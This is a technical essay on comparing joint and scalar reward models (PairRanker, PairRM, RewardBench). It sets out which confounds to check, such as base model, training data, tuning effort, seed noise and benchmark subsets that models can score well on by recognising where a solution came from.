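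The summarization results are easier to trace because Jiang and colleagues list the same baseline scores as the original papers. Ravaut and colleagues obtained the SummaReranker scores with a 370-million-parameter model that uses RoBERTa-large. Liu and Liu obtained the SimCLS scores with RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters.

PairRanker's encoder in that test is less certain. Jiang, Lin and Ren first published its summarization scores in *PairReranker* (2022), an earlier version of the work that doesn't name the encoder. The 2023 paper repeats those scores and lists DeBERTa-v3-large as PairRanker's encoder. If the earlier runs also used it, the comparison with SummaReranker changes both the encoder and whether candidates are read jointly.

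### Summarization, CommonGen and translation

In these three tests, one language model writes many outputs for the same input and the ranker picks one. In CommonGen, the model has to write a sentence using a given set of concepts, and in the translation test it translates Chinese into English. ROUGE-1, CIDEr and BLEU all measure overlap with human-written references. The default output is the one the language model's own search procedure ranks first.

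| Test | Default output | SimCLS | SummaReranker | PairRanker, single pass | PairRanker, full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, ROUGE-1 | 44.56 | 46.67 | 47.16 | 47.29 | 47.39 |
| CommonGen, CIDEr | 15.48 | 14.99 | 15.29 | 15.93 | 15.86 |
| CommonGen, BLEU | 14.62 | 14.50 | 14.13 | 15.30 | 15.40 |
| Translation, BLEU | 19.29 | 18.93 | 19.40 | 20.36 | 20.47 |

SimCLS's summarization score is not comparable with the others because SimCLS chose among 16 summaries generated by BART, while PairRanker and SummaReranker chose among 30 generated by another model, PEGASUS. The original comparison ranks SummaReranker above SimCLS, but when Ravaut and colleagues ran SummaReranker on 15 BART summaries per article, it scored 46.50, slightly below SimCLS.

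The number of summaries matters too. SummaReranker scored 46.83 with 15 PEGASUS summaries and 47.16 with 30. That 0.33 increase is larger than PairRanker's 0.23 lead over SummaReranker.

Jiang and colleagues attribute PairRanker's larger lead on CommonGen and translation to shorter outputs, which they argue resemble each other more and so make direct comparison more useful. The reference texts average 13 words on CommonGen and 31 in translation, compared with 70 in summarization.

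The pattern is consistent with a benefit from joint attention, but it could also reflect how well the baseline was tuned. PairRanker's lead over SummaReranker is small in summarization, where SummaReranker's score comes from its own developers. The lead is large on CommonGen and translation, where Jiang and colleagues, who developed PairRanker, trained SummaReranker themselves in what they call "our setup". On CommonGen, both baselines picked worse sentences than the default, which could indicate poor tuning.

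Results from other summarization datasets give the length explanation mixed support. On XSum, where summaries average 23 words, Ravaut and colleagues improved PEGASUS by only 1.31% at best, and choosing among 30 summaries made it 0.53% worse. Liu and Liu also found a smaller gain on XSum and suggested that its one-sentence summaries leave less variety to choose from. But on Reddit TIFU, where summaries average only 21 words, SummaReranker improved PEGASUS by 9.34%. Short outputs are therefore not always a problem for a ranker that scores them separately.

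The training procedures are also most alike in the summarization test. In the 2022 version, PairRanker trained on one good and one bad summary per article, as SummaReranker did. Both used the same optimizer, maximum learning rate, warm-up and number of passes through the data. With these settings matched, PairRanker beat SummaReranker by 0.13 ROUGE-1 points when using the selection method that requires less compute.

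The results on GPT-3 are more favourable to PairRanker. Jiang and colleagues applied the trained rankers, without further training, to 15 GPT-3 outputs for each of 1,000 inputs per task. In summarization, PairRanker led SummaReranker by 0.86 (40.48 to 39.62). PairRanker may perform better on text from an unfamiliar model because of joint reading, but a stronger encoder could have the same effect.

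### 110 runs against 11

PairRanker also uses much more compute, since ranking 11 responses takes 110 runs instead of the 11 a scalar model needs. Each run is longer because it contains two responses. At MixInstruct's average lengths of 20 tokens for a prompt and 66 for an answer, PairRanker processes about 16,700 tokens per prompt, compared with about 950 for a scalar model.

The 110 results fill a matrix of margins, where each margin is the difference between the two scores. Jiang and colleagues tested three ways to turn the margins into a choice:

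- MaxLogits adds up a response's margins over all its comparisons, so a clear win counts for more than a narrow one.
- MaxWins counts the comparisons that a response wins.
- The single bubble pass starts with one response, compares it with the next, keeps the winner and continues to the end of the list.

The bubble pass takes 10 comparisons for 11 responses. Its update rule uses each pair in both orders, so it needs 20 runs, still nearly twice as many as a scalar model. For the 30 summaries per article, the full matrix takes 870 runs, the bubble pass 58 and a scalar model 30.

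In summarization, PairRanker scored 47.39 with MaxLogits and 47.29 with the bubble pass, while SummaReranker scored 47.16. So 0.10 of PairRanker's 0.23-point lead comes from the extra runs used to aggregate the full matrix. Jiang and colleagues call MaxLogits "much better" than MaxWins, but the gap in summarization is only 0.10, and on CommonGen's CIDEr measure MaxLogits does slightly worse than both MaxWins and the bubble pass.

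A simple model shows why aggregation could matter more elsewhere. Suppose each margin equals the true difference in quality plus a random error, and the errors are the same in both orders but independent across pairs. Summing each response's margins over all N − 1 opponents then multiplies the signal-to-error ratio between any two responses by √(N/2), which is 2.3 for 11 responses. If the errors are normally distributed, a ranker that orders a given pair correctly 70% of the time by direct comparison would order it correctly 89% of the time from the totals, even though its individual comparisons are no more accurate.

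Real errors are less independent than that. A ranker that overrates a response for its length will probably do so against every opponent, and averaging can't remove the mistake. The small gain in summarization suggests that many of PairRanker's errors repeat across opponents. But Jiang and colleagues report no bubble-pass result for MixInstruct, so aggregation could explain more of PairRanker's lead there.

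More comparisons don't guarantee a better choice either. In *Incremental Beam Manipulation for Natural Language Generation* (2021), a pairwise reranker did about as well as one that scored each output alone when there were up to 10 outputs. With 30 outputs, the pairwise reranker was significantly worse, despite needing far more runs. In *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024), Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues found that with many texts to rank, a better aggregation rule could use as few as 2% of the comparisons and perform about as well as with the full set.

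A fair comparison can equalise computation by testing both models on single pairs, with one run of the joint model per pair. Alternatively, it can average the scores of ten scalar models trained from different random seeds, which also takes 110 runs for 11 responses.

### How much order averaging can add

Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order of the responses during training to make PairRanker's predictions more consistent. At test time, all three of their selection methods also combine both orders.

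Liusie and colleagues write order averaging as a formula:

p = ½ [p₁ + (1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is the probability that A is better when A comes first, and p₂ is the probability that B is better when B comes first. Suppose the model gives A an 80% chance when A comes first, and B a 60% chance when B comes first. The two verdicts conflict, and averaging A's chances of 80% and 40% gives A a 60% chance. Liusie and colleagues also describe a correction that needs only one run per pair instead of two. It estimates the average preference for a position across many pairs and subtracts it.

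Jiang and colleagues report that PairRanker gave the same verdict in both orders more than 90% of the time. From that figure it's possible to work out how much order averaging could add to accuracy on single pairs. When both orders agree, averaging leaves the verdict unchanged. When they disagree, exactly one is right, so a single run in a random order is right half the time, while averaging goes with the more confident order. If a share d of pairs gets conflicting verdicts, and the more confident order is right with probability c, the gain is:

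gain = d × (c − ½)

If d is 10%, the gain is 1 percentage point when c is 60% and 2 points when c is 70%. It can't exceed 5 points, even if the more confident order is always right. If consistency is above 90%, all these figures are slightly smaller.

A gain of 1 or 2 points is still as large as many differences papers credit to joint reading. It could be larger on difficult test sets. Jiang and colleagues found PairRanker classified pairs more accurately when the two summaries were further apart in quality, so close pairs probably produce more conflicting verdicts.

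Jiang and colleagues also concluded from the consistency figure in 2022 that the ranker had learned to focus on the content of the two outputs. The figure is weaker evidence for this conclusion, because a scalar reward model is 100% consistent by construction, however badly it judges content, and a joint model that always preferred the longer response would be too.

### The missing baseline

Jiang and colleagues did not report a scalar version of PairRanker, which would take only the prompt and one response as input. This baseline would use the same encoder (DeBERTa-v3-large), five-layer network, loss, BARTScore labels and training pairs, and would receive the same tuning effort. It would have ruled out the encoder, network, loss and training data as explanations for PairRanker's gains, although a version of PairRanker with attention between the responses masked would be a stricter control.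 PairRanker took two days to train on a single GPU, and the scalar baseline would have taken about as long.

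## Match the base model, the training data and the tuning

Papers tend to credit joint reading with gains of a few points of accuracy. A difference in base model, training data or tuning effort can change a reward model's score by as much or more, so these are the first things to check in a published comparison. A scalar version of PairRanker that matched it on all three would have given Jiang and colleagues a controlled comparison.

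### How far the base model moves the score

Ahrabian and colleagues trained 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, on the same small set of prompts and responses. They trained each one with both the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs and regression, in which the network learns to predict the ratings people gave each response. Both methods produce models that score each response separately. For each base model and method, they tried ten learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the network's weights.

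The table compares the Llama 3 model in each size group with the best alternative.

| Size group | Training | Llama 3 model | Best alternative | Gain on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | Bradley–Terry | Llama-3.2-1B, 55.6 | Gemma-2-2B, 69.9 | 14.3 |
| Under 3 billion | Regression | Llama-3.2-1B, 67.8 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 78.6 | 10.8 |
| 3 to 6 billion | Bradley–Terry | Llama-3.2-3B, 56.9 | Qwen2.5-3B, 70.5 | 13.6 |
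| 3 to 6 billion | Regression | Llama-3.2-3B, 77.7 | Qwen2.5-3B, 80.8 | 3.1 |
| Over 6 billion | Bradley–Terry | Llama-3.1-8B, 68.7 | Qwen2.5-7B, 76.1 | 7.4 |
| Over 6 billion | Regression | Llama-3.1-8B, 83.2 | Gemma-2-9B, 88.1 | 4.9 |

The gains of 3% to 14% mentioned at the start are therefore percentage points. Part of the largest gain comes from size, because Gemma-2-2B has about twice as many parameters as Llama-3.2-1B. Qwen2.5-1.5B is closer in size but is still 11.0 points ahead of the Llama model with Bradley–Terry training.

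Across all 21 base models with more than six billion parameters, scores ranged from 54.5 to 76.1 with the Bradley–Terry loss and from 72.2 to 88.1 with regression. A developer who compared a joint model built on one of these base models with a scalar model built on another could get almost any result.

The best base model also depends on the training method. Phi-3-small came second of the 21 with the Bradley–Terry loss and second to last with regression. Joint training may also work better with some base models than others, so a matched comparison on only one is weak evidence. Yang and colleagues' gain from joint scoring, for example, shrank from 10.8 points to 2.1 when they changed the base model.

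Two reward models share a base model only if they start from the same checkpoint. Developers usually publish a raw pretrained network and one or more chat versions, and these make very different reward models. With regression training, Ahrabian and colleagues got 72.9 from the raw Llama-3.1-8B and 83.2 from Meta's chat version. Ai2, a research institute, released its own chat model from the same network at three stages of training. The version trained only on example conversations scored 84.2, the version after preference training 81.6, and the final version 80.2. If a paper gives the base model only as "Llama-3.1-8B", the choice of checkpoint could account for a difference of about 11 points.

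### PairRM against models twenty times its size

The released PairRM illustrates how size can hide or reverse an effect. Jiang and colleagues published it under the LLM-Blender project, which lists six public preference datasets as the model's training data, including Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, OpenAI's summary comparisons, Chatbot Arena conversations and UltraFeedback.

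Lambert and colleagues tested PairRM on RewardBench alongside several eight-billion-parameter models and a scalar model from OpenAssistant that was also built on DeBERTa-v3-large. The overall RewardBench score counts the older test sets at half weight.

| Model | Reading | Parameters | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | Joint | 0.4 billion | 59.2 | 90.2 | 52.2 | 40.1 | 49.0 | 69.6 |
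| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | Separate | 0.4 billion | 54.3 | 83.2 | 22.8 | 75.1 | 34.0 | 58.4 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Separate | 8 billion | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3 | Separate | 8 billion | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| RLHFlow pair-preference | Joint | 8 billion | 85.7 | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 74.6 |

PairRM scores 24.4 and 29.8 points below the two larger scalar models, but 4.9 points above the scalar model that uses the same encoder. Someone who picked only one baseline could argue that joint reading does great harm or that it helps. RLHFlow's joint model scores 26.5 points above PairRM, and joint reading can't explain that gap because both models use it.

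Different developers trained the two DeBERTa models and did not match their data or tuning, so the 4.9-point lead doesn't isolate the effect of joint reading either. The category scores suggest that data matters a lot. PairRM is 29.4 points ahead on Chat Hard and 35.0 behind on Safety. Its score of 40.1 on Safety means it usually prefers the wrong response, which looks more like an effect of its training labels than an inability to compare responses. The same applies to the scalar model's 22.8 on Chat Hard.

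Size probably matters most among small models like PairRM. Ahrabian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models by regression on the same data and got scores of 59.0 with 0.5 billion parameters, 78.6 with 1.5 billion, 80.8 with 3 billion and 86.5 with 7 billion, so most of the improvement came in the first step. The effect can be slight among larger models. In tests by Lambert and colleagues, Tülu 2, a family of chat models from Ai2, rose from 71.7 to 76.1 between 7 and 70 billion parameters, while Qwen1.5-Chat fell from 68.7 to 68.2 between 7 and 72 billion. PairRM's base model, DeBERTa, is an older kind of network than these models, so the figures are only a rough guide to how a larger PairRM would do.

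LLM-Blender compared PairRM with UltraRM, a scalar model of 13 billion parameters, and found them about level. PairRM scored 84.6 and UltraRM 83.7 on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They scored 59.1 and 59.9 on a second set of pairs, and 59 and 56 on human judgements from the MT-Bench test. The project attributes PairRM's strong results to attention in both directions between the responses and to the quality and scale of the preference data, but it reports no experiment that separates the two effects. On RewardBench, UltraRM scored 68.2, nine points more than PairRM.

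Input length also varies with the checkpoint. PairRM reads up to 1,224 tokens of the prompt and 412 of each of the two responses, which together fill its limit of 2,048. A scalar model with the same total limit could read 824 tokens of a response after an equally long prompt, so its input may include a mistake late in a long answer that is cut off from PairRM's. The simplest fix is to cut responses at the same point for both models.

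### What has to match in the training data

Ahrabian and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B with the Bradley–Terry loss and got 68.7, while Zhang and colleagues got 90.56 with the same checkpoint and loss. The main known difference is that Ahrabian and colleagues used fewer than 7,000 training pairs and Zhang and colleagues used about 80,000. Tuning and unstable training may also have contributed, but the 22-point gap between these two scalar models gives a rough idea of how much scores can differ without joint attention.

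Two models trained on the same named dataset may still differ in their training data, because developers select, relabel and filter what they download. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) aimed to compare two ways of training scalar models fairly, and their steps are a good guide to what has to match.

Both models should train on the same prompts and response pairs. Wang and colleagues started from HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Three to five annotators rated each response on five scales, such as helpfulness and correctness, and then said which response was better and by how much.

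Ratings and preferences on the same pair of responses can carry different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still agreed on a preference in 45.5% of cases. Converting ratings into preferences loses those distinctions, so Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of label.

The source of the labels also matters. Wang and colleagues' best model trailed Skywork's 27-billion-parameter scalar model by 5.7 points on Chat Hard. The two were within 2.2 points of each other on the parts with human labels, but Skywork's model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the parts labeled by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-4 had also judged some of Skywork's training data. If a joint model learns from GPT-4's labels and its scalar baseline learns from human labels, the joint model could gain the same advantage.

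Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely, and another 22% whose average rounded to zero. That left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation.

**Overlap with the test set.** After the paper was submitted, the maintainer of RewardBench reported that 42 of the paper's prompts shared a run of at least seven words with a RewardBench prompt. Many of these matches were only common openings, such as a request to act as a novelist. This check therefore flags more than true duplicates, which is safer than missing some.

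They then measured what each decision was worth by retraining a scalar model with 70 billion parameters, repeating the learning rate search each time.

| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| As published | 93.7 |
| Keeping the pairs with widely spread judgements | 92.7 |
| Keeping those pairs and averaging all judgements | 92.3 |
| Preferences converted from the ratings | 92.9 |
| Removing the overlapping prompts | 93.3 |

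Filtering alone improved results by up to 1.4 points, on pairs from a single source with a single base model. The 0.4-point loss from removing overlap may be chance, since Skywork's scalar model on Llama improved by 0.6 points when the developers removed overlapping pairs. This kind of overlap also repeats only the prompts. It would be a much more serious problem if the test set shared whole pairs with the training data.

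A milder form of overlap occurs when the training and test pairs are different but come from the same source. The older test sets in RewardBench include held-out pairs from Anthropic's conversations and OpenAI's summaries, and PairRM trained on both datasets. PairRM is only 5.3 points behind FsfairX-LLaMA3 on the older sets, compared with 37.4 on Reasoning and 47.7 on Safety. Lambert and colleagues note that several strong models on the older sets had this advantage and others did not.

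### The same pairs can give two models different amounts of training

A joint model and a scalar model get different training even from the same file of pairs. An example is training on the 6,766 pairs above in batches of 128.

| | Scalar model | Joint model, one order | Joint model, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences in one pass | 13,532 | 6,766 | 13,532 |
| Updates in one pass | 53 | 53 | 106 |
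| Tokens per pair, with a 200-token prompt and 300-token responses | 1,000 | 800 | 1,600 |

Developers often train a joint model on each pair in both orders to reduce position bias, which doubles the number of updates. A scalar model's loss doesn't depend on the order of the responses, so the swapped copy only repeats the original pair.

Giving the scalar model a second pass over the training data doesn't necessarily make the comparison fair. Wang and colleagues found that more than one pass made their Bradley–Terry models overfit, with much higher validation loss and worse RewardBench scores. Their joint models, which wrote a justification before the verdict, hardly changed with a second pass. It is fairer to show the joint model each pair once per pass, with the two responses in random order, or to use validation data to choose the number of updates for each model. In either case, the paper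 should report how many updates each model received.

Some datasets have more than two responses per prompt. UltraFeedback has four, which makes six possible pairs. One common conversion keeps the best response and a random one of the other three, which leaves one pair. If a joint model trains on all six pairs per prompt and its baseline trains on one, both developers can still truthfully say they used UltraFeedback. The scalar model can also get all six comparisons from four runs of the network, while a joint model that reads two responses at a time needs six runs, or 12 for both orders.

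Scalar models can learn from comparisons between responses to different prompts, which joint models normally cannot do. Sun and colleagues argue that such comparisons can be more useful than comparisons between responses to the same prompt. An experiment that matches the training data should therefore leave out cross-prompt comparisons.

### What gap remained on matched data

Wang and colleagues trained all their models from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1. Alongside the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, they tried two losses that use the strength of the preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". With r₁ as the score of the chosen response and r₂ as the score of the rejected one, they are:

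- Margin loss: L = −log σ(r₁ − r₂ − m)
- Scaled loss: L = −m log σ(r₁ − r₂)

The margin loss pushes the scores apart until the difference is well above m. The scaled loss weights a strongly preferred pair as if it appeared m times in the data. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4 and a "much better" label (m = 3), the ordinary loss is 0.37, the margin loss is 2.31 and the scaled loss is 1.11.

| Model | RewardBench | Best learning rate |
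|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Bradley–Terry, margin loss | 91.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Joint, outputs only the verdict | 90.0 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Joint, writes a justification first | 88.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The gap between regression and Bradley–Terry training was 1.5 points with the ordinary loss and 0.3 with the scaled loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two methods are about equally good if the loss makes full use of the annotations. Because the choice of loss made a difference of 1.2 points, a joint model that learns from preference strength should not be compared with a scalar baseline that learns only which response won.

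The experiment also compares joint and separate reading. The verdict-only joint model and the ordinary scalar Bradley–Terry model both learn only from which response won, and the joint model scored 1.5 points lower. The whole deficit comes from Reasoning, where the joint model scored 90.9 and the scalar model 97.9. By the argument for joint reading, the gain should be largest there, because Reasoning includes pairs of nearly identical programs.

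The readout also changed, since the scalar model used a new linear layer and the joint model had to generate its verdict as text, so this result doesn't show that joint reading hurts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the joint task is harder because the model has to both assess the two responses and compare them. Whatever the cause, strong scalar models can beat a joint model when the base model and the source of the data are the same.

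Ahrabian and colleagues compared regression and Bradley–Terry training on the same two sets of labels and found a far larger gap. Regression scored higher on 37 of their 40 base models, including by 14.5 points on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. They observed more overfitting and instability with the Bradley–Terry loss. The gaps were smaller with stronger base models, so the use of a 70-billion-parameter model may explain much of the disagreement. How each team chose its final models may explain some of the rest.

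### Equal settings are not equal effort

Many papers report that both models used the same hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate and batch size. This can make the comparison unfair, because the best learning rate in the table above varies by a factor of three between models that share a base model and a dataset. If Wang and colleagues had used one rate throughout, it would have favoured some of the models over others.

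Developers also know their own method better than the baseline, and they work on it longer. To raise their best model from 93.7 to 94.1, Wang and colleagues moved its weights further in the direction training had taken them, and tried 28 values for how far to go. They didn't try this on the models that training had failed to improve. This is reasonable when the aim is the best possible model, but the 94.1 shouldn't be used to compare training methods.

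A fair rule is to give each model the same search budget and make every choice on validation data:

- Decide in advance how many training runs each model gets. Settings that only one model has must come out of its budget.
- Let each model use its own best settings within that budget.
- If the best value is at the edge of the range, extend the range. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model and the joint model above both did best at 3 × 10⁻⁶, the highest rate in the search, so either might have improved at a higher one.
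- Choose the settings and the final checkpoint on validation pairs, then run the test once.

Equal numbers of runs don't always mean equal computation. Wang and colleagues needed 8 node-hours (hours on a machine with eight GPUs) for a Bradley–Terry model, 24 for regression and 32 for a joint model that writes justifications. A paper should state both the number of runs and the computation used, so that readers can judge whether the model that needed less computation should have had more runs.

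Wang and colleagues tried the same three learning rates for every model, but they used RewardBench, the test set, to choose among the results. For each run, they tested the last checkpoint and the three with the lowest validation loss, then kept the highest score. That allows up to 12 attempts at the test per model. For the model that predicts five ratings, they also used RewardBench to find the best way to combine the ratings, searching a grid of about four million combinations. That model still scored lower than the one that predicts only helpfulness.

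As with the GPM variants, choosing on the test set inflates the scores, especially for methods whose scores vary most between runs. If the Bradley–Terry runs varied more than the regression runs, this would have made the 0.3-point gap look smaller than it was. Unequal numbers of attempts also bias the comparison. If a model's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of three attempts will be about 0.4 points above the average and the best of 30 about 1.0, so the 27 extra attempts alone add about 0.6 points.

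With a validation set of 352 pairs, each pair changes accuracy by 0.28 points, so chance can easily reorder settings that are a point or two apart. Ahrabian and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose among ten learning rates and several checkpoints, so some of their weaker Bradley–Terry results may come from picking the wrong checkpoint. A few thousand validation pairs would make the choice more reliable.

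### Variation between random seeds

Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds give different models, because the seed determines the order of the training pairs and the starting weights of any new layer. A joint model that answers with an existing token, such as "A", may have no new layer, so it could vary more or less between runs than a scalar model does.

Repeating runs is common in small experiments. Sun and colleagues used five seeds for each setup, and more than 12,000 runs in total, to compare Bradley–Terry training with ordinary classifiers. Large reward models take much more compute to train, and Ahrabian and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both report a single score for each setup, so it is hard to tell how much a RewardBench score normally varies between seeds.

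Changes that should hardly matter give a rough idea of how much scores vary between repeated training runs. Removing 42 prompts from a set of about 10,000 changed the score of Wang and colleagues' model by 0.4 points, and the scores of the 16 GPM variants on Llama had a standard deviation of 0.56. Neither comparison repeats the same training run, and the GPM variants differ in design, so 0.5 points is a guess at the order of magnitude.

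If the standard deviation between seeds is s and each model gets k runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

SE = s × √(2/k)

With s at 0.5 and one run per model, the standard error is 0.71, and chance could produce a gap of up to about 1.4 points in either direction. With five runs each, the standard error falls to 0.32 and the gap chance could produce falls to about 0.6 points. Showing that joint reading adds one point therefore takes several runs of both models, but showing a ten-point gain doesn't, unless one of the models is prone to failed runs. These figures cover only variation in training, and the limited number of test pairs adds further error.

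A baseline's training run can fail. In Ahrabian and colleagues' results, the Falcon3 10B and 3B models scored 57.7 and 58.8 when trained with Bradley–Terry, but 85.9 and 75.2 when trained with regression. A joint model could beat such a baseline by 20 points without being any good. The quickest way to guard against this is to look up the scores other developers have achieved with a scalar model from the same checkpoint, as in the earlier check on GPM's baselines.

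### What a paper should report

A paper that credits a gain to joint reading should give the following for both models:

- the exact starting checkpoint, its number of parameters and any chat or preference training it had already received
- the maximum length of the prompt and of each response, and how many test responses exceed it
- the training pairs, or a recipe that reproduces them, including every filter
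- who or what supplied the labels, and whether either model used ratings or preference strength
- the method for finding overlap with the test set, and the scores after removing it
- the number of sequences, passes and updates, and whether the joint model saw both orders
- the settings and ranges in the search, the number of runs and the computation they took
- the data behind the choice of settings and checkpoint, and the number of times each model took the final test
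- the score of every seed, as well as the average
- the best published score for a scalar model from the same checkpoint.

If the paper omits an item, the model card, training script or configuration file may still contain it. If none of them does, it is safest to treat the item as a possible confound and ask whether it could plausibly account for the whole gain.

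## Check which test pairs carry the gain and whether it exceeds noise

Even if two reward models share a base model and training data, their average scores can differ for reasons that have little to do with joint attention. Nearly all of the gain may come from one kind of test pair, or the gain may be no larger than chance would produce on a test of that size.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, trained a scalar reward model and a joint pairwise model from the same checkpoint, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the same mixture of public preference datasets. The two models are FsfairX-LLaMA3 and RLHFlow pair-preference, which appeared earlier beside PairRM. Their RewardBench scores are:

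| Category | Pairs | Scalar | Joint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 99.4 | 98.3 | −1.1 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 65.1 | 65.8 | +0.7 |
| Safety | 740 | 87.8 | 89.7 | +1.9 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 86.4 | 94.7 | +8.3 |
| Unweighted mean | | 84.68 | 87.13 | +2.45 |

Reasoning supplies about 85% of the gain in the mean. Chat Hard, the category with the most deceptive pairs, barely moves.

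Dong and colleagues write that the joint model does better on reasoning tasks related to coding and mathematics. They call the two models otherwise comparable and leave a fuller comparison to future work. In their discussion, they don't credit the gain to attention between the responses, but a reader who sees that the base model and data are matched could easily do so.

### What else changed between the two models

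| | Scalar model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | New linear layer | Probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" |
| Loss | Bradley–Terry | Cross-entropy on the correct letter |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size | 512 | 128, with examples packed into blocks of 3,072 tokens |

Both models made one pass through the data. The joint model's probability that the first response is better is p_A / (p_A + p_B), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities it gives to the letters A and B.

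The batch sizes may be closer than they look, because 128 full blocks would hold about 490 pairs at 800 tokens per pair, the length in the earlier example. The learning rates differ by a factor of 2.5, and Dong and colleagues don't describe a search that would show whether each rate suited its model.

The readout may have given the joint model a head start. A chat model can already answer a question with "A" or "B", while a new linear layer has to learn its task from scratch. Without any preference training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 73.5 on Reasoning when Dong and colleagues prompted it as a judge, and 64.8 when Lambert and colleagues prompted it. That 8.7-point difference for the same checkpoint is larger than the gap between the scalar and joint models.

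### Most of the gain comes from 447 mathematics pairs

Lambert and colleagues' *RewardBench* reports scores for both models on all 23 subsets of the benchmark. The subsets are small enough that each percentage can be converted back into a number of correct pairs.

| Group | Pairs | Scalar correct | Joint correct | Difference | Effect on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 356 | 352 | −4 | −0.28 |
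| Chat Hard | 456 | 297 | 300 | +3 | +0.16 |
| Safety | 740 | 642 | 664 | +22 | +0.47 |
| Mathematics | 447 | 348 | 424 | +76 | +2.13 |
| Code | 984 | 935 | 931 | −4 | −0.05 |

The joint model's lead on Reasoning comes entirely from mathematics, where it scored 94.9% and the scalar model 77.9%. On code, it got four fewer pairs right than the scalar model. If the Reasoning category contained only the code pairs, the joint model's lead in the mean would fall from 2.45 points to about 0.3.

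Some test pairs affect the mean more than others. Lambert and colleagues give mathematics and code equal weight within Reasoning, although there are more than twice as many code pairs, so one mathematics pair moves the mean by 0.028 points and one code pair by 0.013. A Chat pair moves it by 0.070, over five times as much as a code pair.

The published Safety averages match the subset scores only if the weights of two subsets, with 154 and 250 pairs, are swapped. With the correct weights, the scalar model's Safety score is 86.8 instead of 87.8, and the joint model's lead on Safety grows from 1.9 points to 3.0. That would raise its overall lead excluding mathematics to about 0.5 points.

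### Code pairs test comparison more directly

The code pairs come from HumanEvalPack, a set of 164 programming problems in six languages. The working and buggy versions in each pair have the same style and nearly the same content.

Joint reading should help most on pairs like these. The scalar model already gets 95.0% of them right, which leaves little room for improvement, but the joint model made slightly more errors, with 53 pairs wrong compared with the scalar model's 49.

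The mathematics pairs are built differently. The problems come from MATH, a dataset of competition questions, and the chosen response is the dataset's human-written reference solution. The rejected response is a wrong solution from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI fine-tuned for a study of step-by-step reasoning. Because the correct solutions all come from one source and the wrong ones from another, a model can score well by recognising the source from layout, phrasing or length.

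The scores of other reward models suggest that this happens:

| Model | Mathematics | Code, average |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 95.1 | 60.0 |
| Beaver reward model, 7 billion parameters | 8.7 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024), prompted as a judge | 67.3 | 98.1 |

The first two models are about equally good at spotting bugs, but their scores are at opposite extremes in mathematics. A model that couldn't tell the solutions apart would score about 50%. The Beaver model scores 8.7%, so it very consistently prefers the wrong solutions, which is hard to explain by its skill at mathematics. It's also unlikely that a model with 1.4 billion parameters checks competition mathematics better than GPT-4 Turbo.

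PairRM shows the same split. Its Reasoning score of 49.0 combines 33.3% on mathematics with 64.6% on code. A similar split could explain the 7-point Reasoning deficit of Wang and colleagues' joint model, but checking this would require subset scores.

Lambert and colleagues warn that the format of the Reasoning pairs might contain spurious correlations. They also designed the benchmark so that chosen responses are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. A model with a weaker preference for long responses can therefore gain points without judging content any better. Dong and colleagues found a weak correlation between length and score for their scalar model (0.06 on average), but they report no such figure for the joint model.

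None of this rules out a contribution from joint reading. Seeing a human solution next to a machine-written one could make the difference in style easier to notice. Attention between the responses would then have caused the gain, but the gain would be in recognising sources. The joint model might also have compared the two final answers and checked the step where the solutions diverge. The scalar model had far more room to improve on mathematics than on code, so a real benefit could have appeared there first.

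Three further tests would help to separate these explanations:

- Take the correct and the wrong solution from the same language model. A gain from recognising sources should mostly disappear.
- Pair a human solution with a correct machine-written one. A model that still strongly prefers the human solution is responding to something other than correctness.
- Score only the pairs in which both solutions have about the same length.

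Other benchmarks can help too. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes RM-Bench as testing both sensitivity to subtle content changes and robustness to style.

### What the other subsets add

Chat Hard includes 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, a test designed to fool language models that act as judges. In the largest subset, the rejected response answers a closely related instruction instead of the one in the prompt. In another, the rejected response is a deliberately unhelpful answer written by GPT-4. The scalar model got 177 of the 319 pairs right (55.5%), and the joint model got 183 (57.4%). Both models had plenty of room to improve on these pairs, unlike on code.

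These pairs are weaker evidence than the near-identical programs on whether attention between responses helps. To reject a response that answers the wrong question, a model has to compare it with the prompt, which a scalar reward model can also do.

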